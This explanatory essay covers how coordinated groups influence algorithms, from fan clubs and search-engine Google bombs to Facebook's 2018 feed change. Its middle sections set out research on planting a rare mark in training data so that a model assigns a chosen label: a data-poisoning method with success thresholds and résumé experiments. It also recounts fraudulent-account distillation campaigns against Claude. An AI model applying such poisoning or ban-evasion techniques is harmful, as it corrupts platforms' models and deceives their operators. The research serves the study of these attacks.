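Someone who changes a post and sees it do better can't tell whether the change helped or the post was lucky, but a group can compare many attempts. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports on two years spent with 43 organizers from 12 Chinese fan clubs that try to make pop idols more visible online. The clubs' accounts had between 100,000 and more than a million followers. The organizers form theories about how each platform's algorithm works, test and revise them, and write tutorials for ordinary members, who do most of the liking, commenting and reposting.

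Platforms have changed their rules in response to such fans. In December 2020 the Chinese social network Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list, because fans kept pushing their idols up the main one. In 2023 the South Korean streaming service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to inflate rankings. Fans evidently moved these rankings enough to bother the operators, but we can't tell from this which of the fans' theories were right. Xiao and colleagues studied beliefs and organization, not effects, and they note that users' theories of algorithms are often partly wrong.

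A group can also use its members' data to plan. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), members pool their records to estimate which strategy will work best, and how well, before trying any. The paper concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. This is plausible because a group with a given share of users has more members, and so more data, on a larger platform.

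### Planting a signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, turn strategic classification around. Instead of a firm that anticipates how people will respond to its rule, they study people who anticipate how the firm's model will learn from their data. A share α of the population agrees to alter its data, so the firm trains on the mixture

P = αP\* + (1 − α)P₀,

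where P₀ is the data people would normally supply and P\* is the group's altered version.

One possible aim is to plant a signal. The group adds some mark to its records, turning x into g(x), and wants the model to give a chosen label y\* to anything that carries the mark. Freelancers might put an unusual character in their résumés, for example, so that a platform's model comes to treat the character as a sign of a software developer. The group's success is

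S(α) = Pr[ f(g(x)) = y\* ], with x drawn from P₀,

the share of ordinary records that would get the chosen label if somebody added the mark to them. If members can change both their records and the labels attached to them, Hardt and colleagues prove that

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε).

The terms other than α have these meanings:

- ξ is the most that the mark can occur in unaltered data. If one record in a thousand already carries it, ξ is 0.001.
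- Δ is the strength of the competing evidence. Suppose that 60% of unaltered records with the mark belong to software developers and 20% to database administrators. A group that wants the mark to mean "database administrator" faces a gap of 0.4. Δ is the largest such gap for any kind of record with the mark, and it is never more than 1.
- ε measures how far the firm's classifier is from an ideal one, which would always predict the most common label for each kind of record.

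A small group can succeed because the model learns what a mark means only from the records that carry it. In a pool of a million résumés, a group that controls 1% supplies 10,000 marked résumés. If the mark appears in 0.1% of the rest, everyone else supplies 990. Outsiders' marked résumés can still outnumber the group's among particular kinds of résumé if they cluster there, and the formula assumes they cluster in the way that hurts the group most. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0, it subtracts 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1, from 1, which leaves a guaranteed success rate of 90%. If 1% of other résumés carried the mark, outsiders would supply 9,900 of them and the guarantee would drop to 1%.

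Rearranging the formula gives a share that is always enough to reach a target success rate S\*. For an ideal classifier, that share is Δξ/(1 − S\* + Δξ). The results for Δ = 1 and a target of 90% are as follows.

| How often the mark occurs in other records | Share that guarantees 90% success | Members per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 91,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 9,900 |
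| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A more exact model is easier for a group to steer because it also learns the group's pattern more exactly. Raising ε from zero to 0.05 roughly doubles the share needed in the third row, to 2.1%. The formula assumes unlimited data, so it shouldn't be pushed to its limit. It implies that one person could control an ideal classifier with a mark nobody else uses, since ξ would then be zero, but a real model may learn nothing from a single example.

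Members often can't choose their labels. In that case only those who already have the desired label add the mark, and the guarantee becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ − ε/(1 − ε),

where p is the lowest chance of having that label among all kinds of record. If p is 0.1 and the mark occurs in 0.1% of other records, a 90% guarantee takes 9% of the population instead of 1%.

A group may want to erase a signal rather than plant one, as when video makers want a ranking to ignore length. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) explains why a related goal, breaking the link between a feature and a label, is harder than creating a new one. A group can create a link using a mark that hardly anyone else uses, but to break an existing link it has to outweigh all the ordinary data that support it.

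### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested planted signals on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model on 25,000 of them to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. In some of the training résumés, they inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words. They then put the dash in every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted a skill they had chosen. They trained the model more than 2,000 times in all.

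When the researchers changed the labels as well as the text, the group consistently succeeded with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text of résumés that already had the chosen label, they needed about 10% of those résumés, or 1% to 5% of the whole data set depending on the skill. Even then, the model included the chosen skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

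The theory's explanation is that some résumés point so clearly to another skill that p is close to zero. To check this, the researchers gave random labels to a fraction of the training résumés, which raises p. The text-only method then became much better at controlling the top prediction. Training the model for longer also helped the group, as the theory predicts. Spacing the dashes anywhere from 10 to 50 words apart made little difference.

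These results support the theory's account of what makes a group strong, but the researchers controlled both the group and the platform. They did not have to recruit freelancers, and the simulated platform did not filter out odd characters. On a real platform, workers may be unable to control the labels in the training data, and a worker benefits only if the mark is still in the résumé when the model reads it.

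### Fans who reorder playlists

Music fans have a harder task, since they want a song to reach strangers whose playlists they can't touch. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add one new song to a playlist of their own. The researchers took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to recommend songs to all its users, and trained it on a million playlists that Americans had made on Spotify between 2010 and 2017. The simulated fans controlled between 10 and 20,000 playlists. The researchers measured

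amplification = (share of other people's playlists that get the song recommended) / (share of playlists that the fans changed).

An amplification of 1 means that the song gets recommendations in proportion to the fans' numbers.

The song's position in the playlists greatly affected how often it was recommended. With 200 playlists, the song got no recommendations when fans placed it at random, but reached an amplification of 23 when they followed a shared method for choosing the position. With 2,000 playlists, amplification was 4 with random placement and 11 with the shared method. The most successful method for small groups was to place the song right after songs that few playlists contain. There is little data on what follows these songs, so a single playlist can determine what the model recommends next, much as a few résumés can determine a model's output when they share a rare mark.

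Groups with as few as 60 playlists reached an amplification of up to 25, which gave the song about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. The absolute gains were modest, since an amplification of 23 for 200 playlists in a million means that the song is recommended to about one playlist in 220.

This study comes close to measuring the value of coordination, because the comparison groups had just as many fans, who had already agreed on the song and lacked only the shared method. That method requires knowing which songs are obscure across the whole service, which most fans don't know. But a group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the full effect by using play counts that the researchers collected from Spotify's website in 2024, long after people had made the playlists.

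Other listeners lost little. Even when the group had more than 3% of the playlists, the promoted song displaced one that the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of cases. The losses were spread across songs of every level of popularity, so no particular artist would have lost much. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present the method as a way for little-known artists to be heard, but acknowledge that stars, or anyone who controls many playlists, could use it too. The experiment did not include real listeners, who might have skipped the song and so caused the model to stop recommending it.

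### Apparent agreement

A formula that treats votes as independent can give a misleading result even when an organizer controls only a small share of them. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a post and opinion is evenly divided. If they vote independently, chance will rarely move the yes share more than one percentage point from 50%. If an organizer gets 1,000 of them to vote yes and the rest split evenly, the yes share will be 55%.

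In training data, too, a firm could put an odd dash down to personal habit if one freelancer used it 100 times, but if 100 freelancers each used it, it would look like a pattern in the population. Coordinated activity on one system can also affect another. Xiao and colleagues recount that in 2018 activists had allies on Reddit upvote posts about Donald Trump in large numbers, and Google came to associate the word "idiot" with his picture.

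### Fast redeployment

The best-documented example of a group adapting quickly involves rules about access, not ranking. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to one of the companies, MiniMax, and reports that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

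Anthropic also describes commercial networks that replace each banned account with a new one, including one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but the speed is easy to believe because an operator who controls every account can redirect them all by changing one instruction. A platform that reviewed its data once a week would be studying tactics the operator had already abandoned. Fan clubs are probably slower, because their organizers have to write new tutorials and persuade people to follow them.

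### Free riding

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it, because each can benefit without doing any of the work. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists this free riding among the classical problems that groups trying to influence algorithms also face.

Even fan clubs, whose members are unusually devoted, struggle to get most of their followers to take part. The organizers whom Xiao and colleagues interviewed guessed that about 10% of a club's followers join in simple daily tasks such as liking posts. They guessed that only 3% to 5% take part in complicated campaigns, though perhaps 20% do so for a new album or a major award. By these estimates, a club with 500,000 followers could usually count on 15,000 to 25,000 people for a complicated campaign. The organizers rely heavily on emotional appeals because rational arguments alone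 don't bring out enough members.

Hardt and colleagues add free riding to their model. Joining costs c, members get a benefit of S(α), and everyone else gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining makes sense if S(α) − c > γS(α), or

S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

If joining costs 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, the group's success rate must exceed 50% before anyone has a selfish reason to join. With a mark that occurs in 0.1% of other records, a group made up of 0.2% of the population is large enough to reach that rate. Somebody has to pay or inspire people to take part until then, after which the group sustains itself. But if outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the required success rate is 200%, which is impossible.

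A planted signal is especially open to free riding, since anyone who hears about the dash can add it to a résumé after others have done the work of training the model. An operator with 10,000 accounts avoids this problem because the person who does all the work also gets all the benefit.

### Imperfect execution

Some members will misunderstand their instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extend the 2023 guarantee to a group in which a share α₁ of the population carries out the plan correctly and a share α₂ gets it wrong. For an ideal classifier,

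S ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) · ξ₂ · Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) · ξ · Δ.

Here ξ₂ is how often the mistaken records carry the right mark, and Δ₂ is how strongly those records favor a wrong label. An error does active harm only if both are above zero. In the earlier example, the group makes up 1% of the population and its mark occurs in 0.1% of other records. If a fifth of its members mistakenly use a completely different mark, the guarantee falls from 90% to 88%, because fewer records carry the right mark. If they instead use the right mark with the wrong label, it falls to 63%, because they train the model to do the opposite of what the group wants.

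Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members making errors. In a group with 0.5% of the data, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60% when many members got both the character and the label wrong. Errors in the character alone did much less damage. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. More members of the larger group followed the plan correctly (about 60 résumés against 45), so the other members' mistakes must have canceled out part of their work. Training existing members can therefore help an organizer more than recruiting new ones.

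### Groups at cross purposes

Several groups may try to influence the same model. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, find that rivals lower a group's guarantee by, for an ideal classifier,

(how often rivals' records carry the group's mark) × (rivals' share of the population / the group's share).

Rival groups are those that want different labels. In theory, if two rivals are equally large and 10% of each one's records carry the other's mark, each loses 10 percentage points. If they use the same mark on every record, neither has any guarantee left. Karan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two groups that used the same character for different labels both did much worse. In one case, groups that used different characters also worsened each other's results, perhaps because the model treated the characters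 as similar.

Battiloro and colleagues (2026) analyze how groups of equal size affect each other. Groups that use the same mark for the same label count as one large group. Groups with unrelated marks neither help nor hurt each other, so splitting a movement into four such groups leaves each with a quarter of the movement's strength. Groups that want different labels for the same mark eliminate each other's guarantees. In simulations with four groups that together held 40% of the data, the average guarantee was 97% when the groups were of similar size and wanted the same label, and close to zero when they wanted different labels.

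A group with a guarantee of zero may still succeed. The paper also reports tests of ordinary classifiers trained on census and synthetic data that two groups had altered. In 60 comparisons, groups always did at least as well as the guarantee with one common type of model, and fell short twice with another. A platform can't count on rivalry between groups to protect it, since rival fan clubs that promote different songs in different parts of a service may never interfere with each other.

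### Correlated behavior

The coordination that makes a group effective also leaves traces. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. A single request from such a campaign could look harmless, but it looked suspicious when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

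A rare mark is also easy to filter out once the firm discovers it. In the example with a million résumés, about ten of every eleven that carry the mark belong to the group. The firm could discard every marked résumé and lose fewer than 1,000 from people outside the group, or it could delete the character. A common mark would be harder to remove without harming other people, but the group would need far more members to make it work. The firm has to find the mark first, though, and Hardt and colleagues think subtle marks, such as a watermark that viewers can't see, are easy to come by.

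Groups can also disguise their accounts. Anthropic found that the third company, Moonshot, was harder to recognize as a single operation because it used several types of account. Extra accounts and payment methods cost money but leave the planted signal intact. If members vary that signal, they bring back the errors that Karan and colleagues measured.

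## How websites respond to changes in search ranking

Website owners have been adapting to search engines since the 1990s, and Google has repeatedly changed its rules in response. Much of this contest has been over links, because Google's original method treated a link to a page as a vote for it.

### Links as votes

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced the method with an idealized reader who surfs the web at random. A page's score is the share of time this reader would spend on it:

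PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages on the web. The sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The reader follows a link with probability d, usually set at 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. Lecture slides from the University of Windsor (2023) compare links to votes, which count more when they come from an important page and more when that page has few links.

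If a newspaper's page has a score of 0.02 and contains 10 links, each link passes on 0.85 × 0.02/10 = 0.0017. Each link on a hobbyist's page with a score of 0.0002 and two links passes on 0.000085, so a link from the newspaper is worth 20 times as much. The newspaper loses almost nothing by adding one more link, but the site that receives it may gain visitors and sales. People therefore began to buy, sell and swap links.

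### Google bombs

Google also treats the clickable words in a link as a description of the linked page. In a Google bomb, a group of people use the same words to link to somebody else's page, so that it ranks for a phrase its owner would not choose. In October 2003 George Johnston, a programmer who wrote a liberal blog, started a campaign to link the words "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush's official biography. The biography did not contain the phrase, but it became Google's top result for it in about six weeks. Johnston gave this account to The New York Times, and Cole (2004) reposted the article to a mailing list in *re interne politics*.

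According to the same article, some Google bombs may have needed only 20 links. The popularity of the linking sites mattered more than their number, and obscure phrases were easiest to target because few other links competed for them. In the résumé experiments, small groups could influence a model with a rare mark for much the same reason. *Deconstructing Google bombs* (Tatum, 2005) found 2,690 pages that linked to Bush's biography, on roughly 1,000 sites. About 43% of these sites were blogs or personal pages, most of which were taking part in a bomb, and another 43% were government sites with ordinary links.

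Conservative bloggers responded within weeks by linking the same phrase to Michael Moore, Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton. Google's director of technology, Craig Silverstein, at first played the problem down, saying that bombs worked only on obscure queries, but a campaign in 2004 succeeded with a common word. An anti-Semitic site had become the top result for "Jew", and Google resisted a petition to remove it. Bloggers then linked the word to Wikipedia's article, which took first place in about a month. They used the technique of a Google bomb, but arguably made the ranking more accurate, as the health educators' respellings did for a moderation classifier.

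Google introduced a general remedy in January 2007, more than three years after Johnston's campaign. Moulton and Carattini (2007) announced in *A quick word about Googlebombs* that an improved analysis of links would detect many Googlebombs, and that searchers would usually see articles about the prank instead of its target. The change was small because there were fewer than a hundred well-known Googlebombs. Google made it largely because people had begun to think the results expressed the company's own opinion.

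But the old links remained on the web. In September 2006 the White House had moved Bush's biography and redirected the old address to a page about the current president, according to Search Engine Land's *Bush*. Barack Obama therefore inherited the links when he took office, and his page came up first for "failure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009). Cutts explained for Google in *Detecting Googlebombs* that it used two programs against the bombs. One suppressed known bombs all the time. The other looked for new bombs, but it had to process the entire index of the web, so Google had run it only five or six times in 2008. An earlier run had missed the one for "failure".

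After the press coverage, Google ran the detector again, and it caught both "failure" and a new bomb that had linked "cheerful achievement" to Obama for only days. But in November 2009 the query "who is the failure" still led to Obama's page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2009). Dan Savage's site about Rick Santorum also outlasted the 2007 change by about five years. It may have been harder to classify as a bomb because the site was about the meaning its supporters gave the word "santorum".

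### Paid links and the Penguin update

People who bought links to attract customers had more reason to persist than pranksters who wanted a laugh or a political point. On April 24, 2012, Google released the Penguin update, which lowered the rankings of sites that appeared to have collected links through manipulation. Google estimated that it affected 3.1% of searches in English and a larger share in languages with more spam. Google released five more versions by October 2014. The largest, in May 2013, affected 2.3% of searches.

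Owners whose sites lost rankings in Google's Penguin update could ask other sites to remove bad links, or send Google a list of links to disregard. They could also look for more good links, since Google's John Mueller said in 2015 that Penguin considered the proportion of good links to bad. But a site could recover only when Google next ran the update. An owner who finished cleaning up just after the October 2014 release had to wait almost two years.

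Penguin also gave websites a reason to buy bad links to a competitor's site, since those links could lower its ranking. In September 2016 Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system, where it works continuously and ignores bad links instead of demoting the site. That change removed much of the reason to attack competitors this way and ended the long waits. But a site that buys links for itself now loses only their price if Google ignores them, so trying again is less risky than before.

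Google's estimates count the searches whose results changed, so they do not measure how much the trade in links shrank. The trade clearly did not disappear. Google's current spam policies still prohibit paying for links with money or free products, exchanging them on a large scale, and hiding them in widgets or forum signatures. Google accepts paid links as a normal form of advertising if the seller tags them so that search engines do not count them. It introduced the first such tag, "nofollow", in 2005. That July, students in Tatum's class still got a library project to the top of Google for "issues that matter". The tag works only if people choose to use it, and someone who sells links for their effect on rankings has a strong reason not to.

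### A year of product searches

Many sites that review products earn money from affiliate links, which lead to a shop that pays the site a commission on sales. A high position in Google brings such a site more buyers whether or not anyone has tested the products. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied search results for 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They did this first on August 24, 2022, and then about every two weeks from October 26, 2022, to September 19, 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during the study.

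Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% of those from Bing and 41% of those from DuckDuckGo, whose results were very similar to Bing's. The share was 18% for ChatNoir, a simple research search engine, and only 2.35% in a large general collection of web pages. The comparison with the general collection exaggerates the problem, because people who search for the "best headphones" want reviews, and only 7% of that collection were reviews. But the top-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text, on average, than the lower-ranked ones.

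After Google's updates, spam sites often vanished from the results, either immediately or within the two weeks an update usually takes to roll out. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the strongest effect, removing several spam sites entirely. The researchers collected no results between August 24 and October 26, so they could not separate the effects of the two updates.

Bevendorff and colleagues' main measure over time was the number of affiliate links that only one page in twenty exceeded. In Google's results, this number dropped considerably after September 2022. It fell again after an update in February 2023, and by a smaller amount after one in April. The paper shows these drops in a chart but does not give their sizes. Between updates, pages with many affiliate links slowly became more common in the results again. The paper calls the improvements "mostly short-lived" without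 saying how long they lasted, though the dates of the updates suggest weeks or months.

The largest change was at Bing, where the same measure fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023 but remained rather high. Bing says less about its updates than Google does, so the researchers could not tell whether Bing had cracked down on spam or had benefited when Google's updates drove some spammers out of business.

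By the end of the year, Google's results had improved somewhat. They contained less affiliate spam than at the start, and in the last two collections affiliate pages were less concentrated in the top positions. Earlier, pages had on average about 0.2 fewer affiliate links with each step down the ranking, or almost four fewer in twentieth place than in first. At the end, the difference was little more than one link. But the variety of words on the pages declined steadily in all three search engines, which Bevendorff and colleagues took as a sign that overall quality might not have improved. Word variety is weaker evidence than the number of affiliate links, because longer pages tend to repeat more words even when they are well written.

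### Mass-produced pages and borrowed reputation

The study also recorded two ways of getting around Google's judgment of a site. Some spam sites had started as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to publishing huge numbers of pages made from Amazon search results. Others had probably been taken over by new owners or hijackers, who could then use the reputation that the previous owners had built. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the 30 sites that appeared most often. Bevendorff and colleagues inferred that attaching a low-quality review section to a respectable publication was lucrative.

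In March 2024 Google introduced spam policies against these practices. The policy on scaled content abuse covers large numbers of pages that someone creates mainly to manipulate rankings and that offer readers little. It applies however the pages were made, so an owner cannot escape it by having people write them instead of AI. A related policy covers people who buy an expired domain, such as a former school's, and fill it with casino pages. (Google's rules now also forbid attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results.)

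The policy on site reputation is harder to apply. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, and an outside company can exploit this by paying a trusted site to host its pages. Google's example of a violation is a medical site that carries a page about the "best casinos". But newspapers have always published material by outsiders, so human reviewers look at whether the host actually controls the page. They consider its design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business publication had copied from a seller. It would probably accept a freelancer's cooking column with affiliate links if the host supervised and branded it.

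Publishers can respond by closing such sections or by properly overseeing them. They can also add an editor's name and matching graphics without changing the contents. The signs reviewers look for are also proxies for control, although cosmetic changes are less likely to fool a person than to fool a program that counts links.

Google has since changed how it enforces this policy in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Reviewers can penalize offending pages in results shown to searchers elsewhere, but for searchers in the area, Google may instead treat those pages as separate from the main site and rank them on their own merits. The European approach resembles the 2016 version of Penguin, which removed an unearned advantage without adding a punishment. Researchers could compare the same page's rankings in Paris and New York to measure how much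 the penalty lowers a page's ranking beyond removing that advantage.

Bevendorff and colleagues last collected data six months before Google's March 2024 announcement. Their data show the problem Google was trying to solve, but not how fast publishers responded to the new policies or how much spam remained. Repeating the same searches would help answer both questions.

### Why the editing may never stop

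Competitive search theory models publishers as players in a game, where each edits its pages to outrank the others and the search engine sets the rules. The game is in equilibrium when no publisher can do better by editing again. In the simplest models, equilibrium is easy to reach for a single query because every publisher can write the page that the search engine scores highest.

Most publishers care about several queries, however. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, analyze a game in which each publisher has one page and divides its emphasis among m queries. A page's score for a query rises with its emphasis on that query up to a peak p. Beyond the peak the score falls, much as a search engine might penalize a page that repeats a keyword too often. Each of the n publishers wants to rank first for as many queries as possible. Nachimovsky and Raiber prove that an equilibrium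 exists only if

p ≤ 1 / max(⌈2m/n − 1⌉, 1),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With two publishers and three queries, the limit is one half. If the peak is any higher, at least one publisher can always gain by editing.

Even when an equilibrium exists, the publishers may never reach it. The table below adapts an example from the paper to two shops, A and B, that compete for searches about tents, stoves and boots. The peak is 50%, and each number is the percentage of a page that is about a given product.

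| Edit | A's page (tents, stoves, boots) | B's page (tents, stoves, boots) | A ranks first for | B ranks first for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 40, 0 | 20, 30, 50 | tents, stoves | boots |
| B edits | 30, 40, 0 | 40, 50, 10 | nothing | all three |
| A edits | 50, 30, 20 | 40, 50, 10 | tents, boots | stoves |
| B edits | 50, 30, 20 | 0, 40, 30 | tents | stoves, boots |
| A edits | 10, 50, 40 | 0, 40, 30 | all three | nothing |
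| B edits | 10, 50, 40 | 20, 30, 50 | stoves | tents, boots |
| A edits | 30, 40, 0 | 20, 30, 50 | tents, stoves | boots |

After six edits, both pages are back where they began. Every edit was a best response to the other shop's page, though sometimes another edit would have done just as well. If each shop had devoted half its page to tents and half to stoves, neither could have gained by a further change, but their edits did not lead them to that split.

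If there are at least as many publishers as queries, however, an equilibrium always exists, because the publishers can specialize. The model assumes that publishers know the ranking function and care only about first place. It shows that endless editing is possible, but not how common it is.

A stable result can also be bad for searchers. Suppose 60% of the people who type "jaguar" want the animal and 40% want the car. A search engine that ranks pages only by how likely they are to be relevant will always put a page about the animal above an equally good page about the car. If only first place brings visitors, every publisher will write about the animal, and the 40% who want the car will find nothing useful. *Driving the Herd* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2021) cites an earlier game-theoretic result that ordinary relevance ranking reduces the range of topics publishers cover.

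A search engine can counter this by rewarding results that differ from those above them. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) find that under two representative methods of diversifying results, competition between publishers may have no equilibrium, so publishers may keep rewriting their pages. They also describe a way to design diverse rankings that guarantees stability, at least in a model where publishers know the ranking function.

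### Copying the winner

Publishers do not know the ranking function, so the pages that already rank first are their best evidence of what raises a page's rank. Researchers have tested how people respond by running small competitions in which students rewrite short texts over several rounds and earn extra course credit for ranking high.

Goren and Tennenholtz ran 240 such competitions with 100 students. In some of them, the researchers wrote a text and put it in first place whatever its score. For the query "barbados", for example, they might plant a text about the island's flag or one about tourism. The students' texts moved toward the planted text's subtopic. Short planted texts led students to write shorter ones, and planted texts that did not answer the query led them to write less relevant ones. Students even used the query's words less often after seeing a winner that avoided them, contrary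 to the usual belief that search engines reward keywords. A ranking error can therefore spread as publishers imitate the page that benefited from it.

Nachimovsky and Raiber gave 84 students a harder task, with ten rounds and three queries for each topic. Losing texts again became more like the winning ones, but the winning texts kept changing too, perhaps because a student who ranked first for one query was still trying to win the other two. It is harder for one page to rank first for several closely related queries when the ranking system distinguishes between them. About two-thirds of the winning texts won all three queries under a system that combined nine measured features, compared with fewer than 9% under a neural network that scored how well the text matched the query.

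Some students could use AI writing tools, and they produced texts less similar to earlier ones than the other students did. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *CSP*, where they let AI agents compete on their own. The agents also copied winners, and their texts were more alike than those of students in a similar competition. The gap in outright copying was small, though. After seven rounds, four students had produced an average of 3.8 different texts per round, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 for four agents, depending on the agents' instructions.

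In each competition, all the agents ran on the same small 2024 model and differed only in an assigned personality, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, so some similarity was inevitable. Changing the model mattered more than changing the instructions or the ranking. In one competition with five agents using Google's Gemma 2, only about half the texts were eventually different from one another. Agents told not to copy produced more varied texts, but the quality and relevance of the top-ranked ones were mostly lower.

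These experiments are good evidence that publishers copy winners when they have little other information. They are weaker evidence about the web as a whole, because the texts were at most a few hundred words long, nobody could buy links, and the researchers told students which queries to compete for.

### Are search engines losing?

Bevendorff and colleagues found that the amount of affiliate spam in Google's results fell over the year they studied. They had considered three possibilities: that search engines were losing to spammers, that they were winning, or that spam came and went as each side adjusted. They judged the third most likely. Their measurements support a more moderate conclusion than their statement that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game that is SEO spam." The study covers only one year and a kind of search that especially attracts spammers, so it cannot show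 whether Google was better or worse a decade earlier.

Studies of search results are also prone to survivorship bias, because they count the spam that got through and miss whatever the search engine stopped. Suppose spammers make 1,000 pages in one year and a filter stops 990 of them. The next year they make 3,000, and the filter stops 2,980. The number of spam pages in the results has doubled from 10 to 20, although the share the filter stops has risen from 99.0% to 99.3%. Visible spam correctly shows that searchers are worse off, but it is a poor measure of whether the filter works.

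The comparison with ChatNoir does not solve this problem. ChatNoir returned fewer spam pages than the commercial search engines, but hardly anyone has a reason to optimize pages for a research tool. It also searched a fixed collection of popular pages that left out much of what Google has to filter. If ChatNoir had Google's audience, spammers would study its simple formula and probably defeat it quickly.

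Changes in the results are ambiguous too. The two shops in the earlier example kept replacing each other at the top while the ranking rule stayed the same. Some of the movement that Bevendorff and colleagues saw between updates could likewise have come from publishers competing with one another rather than from spammers getting around Google's latest change. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which pages Google had blocked and when, as well as which reached the top 20.

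## How publishers and political parties respond to engagement-based feeds

When a feed's operator changes how much likes, comments and shares count in ranking posts, publishers and parties have a reason to change what they say. The best-known case began in January 2018, when Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* explains why the company did this and what followed, using internal documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal.

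### Facebook's 2018 change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with each other. He told product managers to switch from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

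According to the documents, Facebook was also worried about falling engagement, a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff never fully worked out why, though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem. They feared that users might eventually leave. A feed full of friends' conversations could serve both motives, but the worry about engagement later made Facebook reluctant to accept any fix that reduced comments.

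To measure how much meaningful interaction a post produced, Facebook gave points to each action:

- A like was worth 1 point.
- An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5.
- A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30.

Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The table leaves out these multipliers. It scores two invented posts, a popular recipe and a taunt aimed at people from another town.

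| Action | Points each | Recipe | Taunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 1,000 (1,000 points) | 100 (100 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 40 (200 points) | 80 (400 points) |
| Plain reshares | 5 | 20 (100 points) | 20 (100 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 10 (300 points) | 60 (1,800 points) |
| Total | | 1,070 actions, 1,600 points | 260 actions, 2,400 points |

The taunt scores 50% more than the recipe with about a quarter as many actions. The scoring does not distinguish a comment that thanks the author from one that insults another reader. If two people trade ten long insults each, they add 600 points, the same as 600 likes. Facebook used comments as a proxy for meaningful contact, but starting an argument is an easy way to get them.

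The change did achieve some of what Facebook wanted. According to tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Tests on users can also easily miss a change in what publishers write.

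### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. The BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", his example, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant and all the shares were plain ones, the post earned 545,000 points in Facebook's ranking before multipliers. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

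BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. The traffic figures also complicate Peretti's account, because they show that being divisive was not enough to protect a publisher. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% of its traffic over the same period, while ABC News lost 12%. Facebook had reduced the reach of publishers in general, and a post can start a huge argument on Facebook without sending many readers to the publisher's site.

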